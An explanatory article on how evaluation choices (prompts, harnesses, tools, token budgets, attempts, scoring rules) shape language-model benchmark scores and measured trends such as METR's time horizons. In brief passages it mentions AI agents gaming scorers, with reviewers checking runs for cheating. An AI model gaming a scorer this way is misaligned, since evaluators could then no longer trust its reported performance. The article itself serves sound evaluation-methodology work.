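# How changes in prompting, scaffolds and test-time compute affect measured AI progress

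## What is tested when a language model gets a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare language models. Forecasters use them to judge how fast the field is moving, by plotting scores against model release dates, fitting a line and extending it. A published score is often labelled with little more than the model's name. But a language model only continues text, so to produce a score, evaluators must decide what text to give it, what tools it can use, how long it may continue, how many tries it gets and which try counts. Evaluators have changed those decisions a good deal since 2020, while the models themselves also improved.

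ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from different tests, although they appear in the same row of a table. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results with two different pieces of software. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model wrote. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

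Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The Next Web pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat, which OpenAI's table gave in a footnote. The like-for-like jump is still very large, but Sol also does better with the extra features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, a different set from the one behind the 7.8%.

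### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is the full set of testing choices behind a score, including the scoring rule. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance on a task: prompting, tools, scaffold, attempts and budget. A toy question helps to tell the parts apart. A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05; how many minutes does the trip take? (205.)

The prompt is the text that the model receives. It can contain only the question, or it can start with several similar questions and their answers, which evaluators call few-shot testing. These examples can show the model the expected answer format, such as "205" rather than "3 h 25 min". A prompt can also include standing instructions. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message about avoiding unnecessary test files and following the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says it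 did not optimise the message for the benchmark, which may be true, but a model tested without the message is tested under slightly different conditions.

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. For example, to find how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05, a model might write that three hours takes the train to 12:40 and another 25 minutes takes it to 13:05, so the answer is 205. An evaluator can ask for the working or include it in the worked examples in the prompt. A reasoning model needs neither, because its developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (training on rewarded attempts).

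Many reasoning models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much reasoning they do. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but its score did not always rise with effort, as it scored 35.2% with effort set to "none". OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort, which is itself a testing choice.

Tools are programs a model can call while answering, such as a web search or a Python interpreter that can subtract one clock time from another. OpenAI's table labels Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, "w/ tools" and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen, "no tools".

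The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. The context is the text the model takes as input at a given moment, and its length is limited. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that OpenAI examined dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so late in a long game the model's early moves were no longer in its context.

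A scaffold can also perform much of the task being tested. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a data-fetching benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows, fetched every page of results and assembled the final submission. The leading models scored 97.5 and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8, so the benchmark barely distinguished frontier models from a short script.

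A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the evaluator chooses among them. Suppose a model answers the train question five times and gives 325, 205, 205, 145 and 205. An evaluator who takes the first answer marks the question wrong. A majority vote (maj@k or cons@k for k samples) submits the most common answer, 205, which is correct. The question also counts as solved under pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, and would even if only one of the five answers were right. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

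The same label can also refer to different scoring rules. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long agent tasks, "Pass@k" counts the tasks on which a model reaches 60% of the marks within k rounds of feedback. This differs from a test in which the model starts afresh on each try, because the model gets comments between tries.

All of these choices use computation. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation used while a model works on a task, rather than during training. Evaluators often limit it with a token budget, the most tokens (pieces of text read or written) that a model may use on one task. Evaluators who apply the same token or money limit to every model compare them at a matched budget. A model's capability curve plots its score against the test-time compute it is allowed, and a single published score is one point on that curve.

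Finally, a score depends on the scoring rule. The benchmark with the helpful scaffold used an automatic judge that gave marks for the structure of the output and for the agent's report on its own run, but didn't check the submitted values against the true ones.

A full statement of a protocol is therefore long, as the appendix of *Atria Dawn* (2026) shows. It lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, as the harness for several benchmarks, with version 2.1.224 used for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and version 2.1.119 for CyberGym. MLE-bench Lite has a 12-hour limit. On one benchmark, a task scores zero if the connection to the model fails or if two attempts fail, so a network fault can lower a model's score.

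### How an agent loop runs

A model that works through a scaffold in many steps is called an agent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe a basic agent that they used for most of the models they tested. Most of them worked at METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. One of their tasks is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does so. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

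For example, the scaffold might send the model the task and a list of the commands it can use. The model writes one command, perhaps to print the example files, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the context. The model reads the output, then writes a script and runs it. When the script returns an error, the model changes it and runs it again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A model that runs out two steps before it would have found the bug scores zero, the same as a model that never understood the task.

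*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the scaffold decides on each turn: which text the model sees; whether its output counts as a final answer, a command or a malformed string; what happens after an error; how to shorten the history as it grows; and when to stop. The model's only record of its earlier turns is what the scaffold puts in the context.

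Loops can be more elaborate. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and its preview version, Kwa and colleagues used a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, then three candidate commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. The whole run still counts as one attempt, even though the scaffold chooses among six commands at every step. They changed scaffolds because both models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. The change was sensible, but it meant that these two models ran in different software from most of the others in the comparison.

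### From scores to a trend

The simplest trend line plots benchmark scores against release dates. Such a line is limited because scores cannot exceed 100%, and 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Kwa and colleagues therefore proposed a different unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, not by how long the model takes or how long it can run unattended.

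They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one-second questions to projects of many hours. Skilled people attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. Each model then made about eight runs at each task, and every run counted as a success or a failure. To each model's results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

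p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, succeeds 50% of the time on one-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found about the same fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in real models.

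To estimate the trend, they regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and the slope of the fitted line gives the doubling time of the frontier time horizon. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at probability q more generally as the inverse of the model's success curve at q. They stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Dates are used only to plot the trend, and the regression has no variable for the protocol.

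The protocol varies across models, for reasons that are hard to avoid. GPT-2's context was too short for the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a zero on every task in the two longer task sets. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested a later substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now picks a scaffold for each new model using a small set of practice tasks, then makes six runs per task under a token and time limit. Staff then check whether the limits were high enough, and reviewers look for runs that gamed the scorer.

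One weakness of the unit is that the human times are estimates, but the fit treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied this assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another weakness is that a tenfold gain is harder at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

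The tasks change too. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, switched testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Running an older model again under a newer protocol is a retest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published in November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

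### How testing practice changed

Early tests of large language models were simpler. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 largely by putting solved examples in front of a question and reading off the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled many written-out solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Tests of agents added tools and stopping rules. By 2026, one set-up in *Atria Dawn* allowed 500 steps per task and up to 64,000 tokens of output each time the model wrote, or at most 32 million tokens per task if the model wrote once per step.

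| Period | Practice | What the evaluator now had to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Few-shot questions | How many worked examples, and which | Brown and colleagues |
| 2022 | Chain of thought and voting | Whether to elicit working; how many samples | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023–24 | Tool-using agents | Tools, scaffold, stopping rule | Kwa and colleagues, basic scaffold |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | A scaffold to suit the model's long reasoning | Kwa and colleagues, scaffolds for o1-preview and o1 |
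| 2025–26 | Budgets of millions of tokens | Limits on steps, tokens and hours | *Atria Dawn* |

The dates are approximate and the practices overlap. Evaluators still use few-shot prompts, and a 2026 agent run may include every practice in the table.

### A common protocol, or the best system of the day

People use a benchmark score to learn either what a model does under a protocol shared with other models, or what the best available system, model and scaffold together, could do at a given date. ARC Prize makes nearly the same distinction between its two harnesses and now reports results from both. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) turns this distinction into a rule for test design: comparisons of models should use the same or an equivalent scaffold for all of them, while in comparisons of complete systems each may use its own.

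Even a common protocol can favor some models over others. OpenAI objects that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under conditions that users of its products never encounter. ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, and that providers can be compared only if they all use the same interface. Both positions seem reasonable, because they concern different questions. But it is a mistake to compare two models using scores from different harnesses, as happened with 99.9% and 7.8%.

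The choice of harness can change estimates of what people could do with a model, and when. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, far behind Astra on either harness. Yet The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. If that result holds up, it is good evidence of what somebody could do with Opus 5, but little evidence of how the model compares with Astra under equal conditions. On a chart, the result belongs at the date when Nvidia's harness existed, which may differ from the model's release date.

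## How can a change in testing method create a trend, or hide one?

A trend line through published time horizons rises when models improve, but also when evaluators test newer models in ways that get more out of them. The regression on release date cannot separate these two causes. Simple algebra shows which changes in testing distort the trend and which do not. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

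### When a protocol effect biases the slope

Suppose the logarithm of a model's measured horizon is

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t)

where t is the release date in years. Base-2 logarithms are convenient, because one unit is then one doubling. The slope b is the number of doublings per year that evaluators would find if they tested every model under one reference protocol. The term e(t) is the protocol effect, the amount by which the testing a model actually received raises or lowers its result compared with the reference. No model has a horizon without some protocol, so b always depends on which reference an analyst picks.

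Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend by ordinary least squares, the standard way to draw a line through points. The slope of such a line is the covariance of y and t divided by the variance of t. Substituting the expression for y gives

fitted slope = Cov(a + b·t + e, t) / Var(t) = b + Cov(e, t) / Var(t)

The constant a drops out because it is the same at every date. The last term is the bias, which is positive if evaluators tended to test later models more favourably and negative if less favourably. A protocol effect therefore biases the trend only if it changes systematically with date. Effects that vary at random from model to model make the slope less certain but don't bias it, although with only a few models they can correlate with date by chance.

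For example, a horizon that goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year has doubled three times, or once every 4 months. Suppose one of those doublings came from a new scaffold used only on the later model. With the old scaffold, that model would have reached 4 hours, so the like-for-like doubling time is 6 months. In the formula, b is 2 doublings a year, e rises from 0 to 1, and the fitted slope is 3.

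A one-off doubling from better testing distorts the trend less in a longer series. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or about 1.76 doublings a year. If better testing had contributed one doubling in total, spread evenly over those six years, the doubling time with testing held constant would be about 229 days. But their exploratory fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and removing one doubling from that year would lengthen it to about four months.

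### Four ways testing can drift

The table below shows five invented models, released six months apart. Under the reference protocol, their horizons double every six months. The other rows show the horizons evaluators would measure under different testing histories, and the doubling time a straight-line fit would give.

| Horizon in hours, by month of release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | Fitted doubling time |
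|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference protocol for all models | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 6 months |
| Newer models better elicited | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | 64 | 4 months |
| A limit binds only on newer models | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 months |
| One change of practice after month 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 4.6 months |
| Equal gain for all models | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 6 months |

If evaluators improve their elicitation every half-year but never retest older models, the measured trend will be too steep. METR's original data has some of this unevenness. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models got the same scaffold with at most minor changes. Both models date from 2024, late in a series that starts in 2019, so the extra work probably steepened the long trend a little. But o3, which came out after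 both, got less elicitation work, which would flatten the most recent part of the trend. The size of either effect can't be calculated from the published scores. Starace (2026) argues in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that time-horizon forecasts "silently embed the confound" when they rely on scores from scaffolds of different quality.

A limit that holds back only newer models makes the measured trend too flat. In the table, a token budget runs out on tasks longer than about four hours, which only the last two models could complete with a larger budget. This can happen even if evaluators never change the protocol, because a budget that was ample for the first model may be too small for the fifth. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the two oldest of six models stopped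 improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

A single change in testing method causes a one-time jump in the results, which is easy to mistake for a change in the growth rate. In the table, the doubling time is six months both before and after the change. But an analyst who fits one line to the first three models and another to the last three gets doubling times of six months and then four months, which looks like acceleration. Testing more models with the new method would show that only a jump had occurred, because their results would fall on a line parallel to the old one.

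The real series has a similar ambiguity. Horizons seem to have grown faster from 2024, when Kwa and colleagues also switched scaffolds for o1-preview and o1. They suggest that growth sped up because developers had started training models to act as agents, which would be real progress, though perhaps a one-time boost. They also warn that, with so few models, the faster growth could be noise.

An equal gain for all models raises the trend without changing its slope. In the table, every horizon doubles, so the trend reaches any given horizon six months earlier. The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues point out that an easy sample of tasks raises the estimates for all models together, so they trust the slope more than any one model's horizon.

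Several of these things can happen at once, and e(t) is their net effect. The effects of a better scaffold and a tight budget could cancel out, leaving a fitted slope that is correct only by chance.

### Ceilings, floors and uneven scales

A change in testing method preserves a trend's slope only if it raises every model's score by the same amount on the chart's scale, and percentage scores make this difficult. Suppose a scaffold adds one unit to every model's log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). A model at 50% rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but a model at 2% rises only to 5% and one at 95% only to 98%, gains of about 3 points each.

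Starace tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. He had predicted that a scaffold which plans before acting would help most on tasks with attached documents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 already solved all of these tasks at the harder level with the simplest scaffold, so planning could not improve their scores there. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so badly on tasks with documents that its results were little evidence about planning either. The prediction failed, but Starace treats the unfavourable results as unreliable too.

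Time horizons have no ceiling at 100%, but the same improvement can still multiply one model's horizon by more than another's. On the success curve that Kwa and colleagues fit, adding g to the log-odds of success at every task length multiplies the horizon by e^(g/β), where β is the curve's slope. With β = 0.86 and g = 1, the horizon becomes 3.2 times as long. A steeper curve gives a smaller multiple. Nguyen and Fithian use one β for all models as their baseline, which makes the multiples equal. This baseline also predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on all but one of their 12 measures.

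Sharing β doesn't fully solve the problem, because difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A scaffold that makes every model slightly more able would therefore multiply a horizon of a few minutes by much more than a horizon of several hours. If older models have horizons in that range and newer models have longer ones, retesting them all with the better scaffold would flatten the trend, even though the scaffold raised every model's ability by the same amount.

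### Two models, two methods

An evaluator can separate the effect of a better model from that of a better method by testing an old and a new model with both an old and a new method. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 60% |

A chart that plots each model's score under the testing method in use at the time rises from 20% to 60%, a gain of 40 points. Under the old method, the new model scores 40%, which is 20 points more than the old model. The new method raises the old model's score by 10 points, to 30%. These two differences account for 30 of the 40 points. The other 10 come from the interaction between model and method (60 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 10), because the new method adds 20 points to the new model's score and only 10 to the old model's.

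The share of the rise credited to the model depends on which change the analyst makes first. If the analyst changes the model first, the score rises from 20% to 40%, and the new method then raises it to 60%, so the model gets credit for 20 of the 40 points, or half. If the analyst changes the method first, the score rises from 20% to 30%, and the new model then raises it to 60%, so the model gets credit for 30 points, or three-quarters.

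Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley value, which credits 25 points to the model and 15 to the method and divides the interaction equally. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, averaged over the six possible orders of three factors to divide progress in image recognition between better algorithms, more computation and more data. The share for algorithms ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on which two models they compared, and hardly changed when they repeated the calculation in log-odds. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same averaging to language models.

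Averaging treats the two changes alike and accounts for every point. But it is a convention, and the four scores don't show that half of the interaction belongs to the method. Averaging can also hide the fact that the benefit of one factor depends on the level of another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives an example from training. It estimates that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computation: a new network design and a new balance between model size and data. The measured rate of progress would therefore differ between small and large scales.

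Part of an interaction can also be an artefact of measuring scores in percentages. If a method raises the old model's score from 20% to 30%, the same gain in log-odds would raise the new model's score from 40% to about 53%. The new model would gain about 13 points and the old model 10, so about 3 of the 10 interaction points would appear even with equal gains in log-odds.

Most published comparisons report only the equivalents of the 20% and the 60%, and the other two scores can't be calculated from them. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, three of the four scores are available. Sol's score with the Provider Adapter harness on the same games is missing, so we don't know how much the harness's effect differs between the two models.

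*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes how, when a scaffold is run on only one benchmark, an analyst can't tell whether it is good in general or merely suits that benchmark. The study partly avoids this problem by running one scaffold on eight benchmarks, which links their results. Measuring a trend over time requires a similar link between models, so at least one scaffold has to be run on both older and newer ones.

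### How common are interactions?

The evidence is mixed. Starace tested five models with each of three scaffolds and found that the scaffolds' effects differed between models far more than chance would explain. He tested for this difference in log-odds, so the percentage scale alone can't account for it.

He had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. After he excluded runs affected by a provider's software error, this held among Anthropic's models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the strongest of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. A change of scaffold could therefore flatten a trend on easy tasks and steepen it on hard ones. However, the simplest scaffold also came with different tools, so the results mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

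*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a smaller example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with each of three scaffolds, and by three tasks with a scaffold that included worked examples. That two-task increase could easily be luck.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), by contrast, gives some evidence that interactions between scaffold and model are small among the 20 pairings it examines on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. It fits each score as a scaffold effect plus a model effect, with no interaction, and the fit explains 98.9% of the variance. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because with 10 scaffolds and 7 models the fit has 16 free parameters for 20 scores and would explain about 79% of the variance in pure noise.

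A scaffold can also affect which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the benchmark CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be variation between runs. If the rest come from the scaffolds, a different selection of tasks could put either one ahead.

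Small interactions are hard to detect because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. If each score in the two-by-two example came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the 10-point interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points. Using the same tasks for all four scores usually reduces the error, as does running each task several times.

### When should the interaction count as progress?

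Whether a new testing method distorts the trend depends on why the newer model gains more from it. A newer model may be better because it can use tools or long budgets that an older one can't. In transcripts of runs by Kwa and colleagues, the model that stood in for GPT-3 could not write a command in the required format even after a reminder. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line at a time, using a separate command for each, while o1-preview edited files without trouble. In a sample of failed runs, repeating the same unsuccessful action accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1.

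A model that keeps running the same broken command gains little from a longer budget, so the newer model's extra gain from tools and time reflects a real skill. An evaluator who took the tools away to make the test fair would hide that skill. McFadyen and colleagues found evidence for this on a larger scale when they gave three generations of models from each of two developers the same scaffold and budgets. The newer generations solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more reliably. They recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which lets the newer models' better use of computation show up as progress.

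The argument for crediting the method is strongest when evaluators built it around the new model. Suppose an engineer spends three weeks fitting a scaffold to the new model, then runs the old model in it unchanged and gets the 30% in the table. With similar effort, the engineer might have built a scaffold in which the old model scores 40%. The gap between the models, each in the scaffold fitted to it, would then be 20 points, the same as under the old method, so the whole interaction would have come from unequal effort.

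Evaluators can check whether a small change to the scaffold would remove the older model's disadvantage. If the older model fails because the scaffold expects commands in a format that only the new model learned in training, an evaluator can change the format, and the failure should not count as a lack of ability. If the older model still can't recover from its own errors after a fair attempt at elicitation, the extra gain the new model gets from the scaffold counts as part of the new model's ability. Evaluators rarely spend weeks on a model that its developer has already replaced, so it is often unknown which case applies.

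Researchers also disagree somewhat about what capability means. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, and recommends treating benchmarks as experimental protocols and modelling their adjustable parts. On this view, the difference between the models is 20 points under one protocol and 30 under the other, and both figures are correct. The full 40 points measure the change in the best available system, including the part due to a better method.

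## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds change the score of one model?

The most direct way to measure a protocol effect is to change the protocol while keeping the model fixed. Evaluators have done this by varying prompts, tools, scaffolds and the amount of memory in the computer the agent uses. The resulting differences in score range from undetectable to about 80 percentage points.

### Early estimates

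On SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a reported bug in the code of a real project, and the scorer checks the fix with tests the agent never saw. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early scaffold that looked up relevant text and added it to the prompt, and the highest came from a later one, CodeR. OpenAI took this as a reason to keep repeating its safety evaluations, since outside developers can improve a model's results after training.

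A gain of 26 points on SWE-bench Lite can't be compared directly with a gain of, say, 10 points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

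1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide, so that CEG = C′ / C.

The definition assumes efficient training, meaning that no cheaper training run would have reached the same score.

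On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, prompting Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to write a chain of thought improved its score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, and both versions were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute (540 / 62). This ratio is an estimate of the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from chain-of-thought prompting. The true CEG could be higher, because the prompting improved the score by more than the larger model did. It could also be lower, because developers would normally train a much larger model on more text, so the larger PaLM probably didn't use its training compute efficiently.

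If developers triple training compute every year, a technique with a CEG of 9 raises the benchmark score as much as two years of compute growth. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run.

These figures depend heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model that learned to call tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a translator, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on mathematics and factual questions, but didn't improve significantly at translation. The gains can also require much more computation to run. LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions, allowed GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on a coding test, but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

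Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other researchers' papers and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data from more recent models. The unit can't be used for tasks that a language model can't do at all without a scaffold, because there is no C′ to estimate. Many agent benchmarks consist of such tasks, which may be why recent comparisons mostly report percentage points.

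### Prompts, scaffolds and hosts

A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives separate figures for prompts and scaffolds. The prompt figures come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Popular testing packages word the instructions differently and use different values for temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Across several such setups, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so this range is unsurprising.

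Changing the scaffold had a larger effect than rewording the question. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had checked, scores differed between scaffolds by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. (These appear to be percentage points.) This is not surprising, because a new scaffold usually changes the prompt, the tools and the rules for shortening the history all at once.

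*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists earlier cases where the same model scored differently under different set-ups. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch's own set-up, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. In Epoch's set-up, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and every such run counted as a failure. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and submit the best one, so part of the gain in such comparisons can come from extra attempts.

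The SWE-bench leaderboard has many more pairs of model and scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports a median raw gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffold for the same model, and 12.0 points between the best and worst model in the same scaffold. Some of the gap between scaffolds is noise or unrecorded change. When teams later resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the results had a median range of 5.4 points. One pair solved 198, then 277, then 314 of the 500 problems, presumably because its developers had improved the scaffold without renaming it.

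SWE-bench Verified is now much less trusted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that benchmark material has entered models' training data. If anything, this probably makes the measured gaps between scaffolds too small, because a model that has memorized a fix depends less on its scaffold to find it.

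Very small tests can make a scaffold look more important than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. GPT-4o's score changed by 26.7 points between scaffolds, a difference of only four of the 15 tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

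When evaluators don't run a model themselves, its score also depends on the company that hosts it. Epoch tested several open-weight models through different hosts and found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in their scores. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. One never received the reasoning-effort setting, so its low, medium and high results came out the same. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.

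Hosts also did noticeably worse with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones such as Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs eventually, but evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible. The newest points on a chart are therefore the most likely to be too low, which would make the trend look flatter at the end.

### The computer the agent works on

Evaluators choose how much memory and processing power an agent gets for installing software and running tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, using the same scaffold and six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher (p < 0.01) with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which ended a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

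Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs but did not significantly change the score, because most of the crashing runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were now helping the agent solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. With tight limits, the machine runs out of memory before they start writing a solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch avoids the problem. The choice of limit can therefore change which of two models does better.

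The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Differences this size can change which of two closely ranked models comes first, but they are small compared with several years of progress.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

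METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a basic agent loop, and Triframe adds planning and a vote on candidate actions before each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have much longer instructions, and their developers have optimised them for their own models. If Claude Code and Codex gave much longer horizons, METR's published figures would understate what people can do with these models.

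In February 2026 METR tested this on its new task suite, after moving from its old testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect. It had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it added measurements for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. The tester modified both products to show the agent how many tokens it had left and to resend requests that timed out. The tester also read transcripts of tasks where the commercial scaffolds did much worse, looked for cheating, and corrected scores where the scorer had rejected a right answer because of a stray space or line break.

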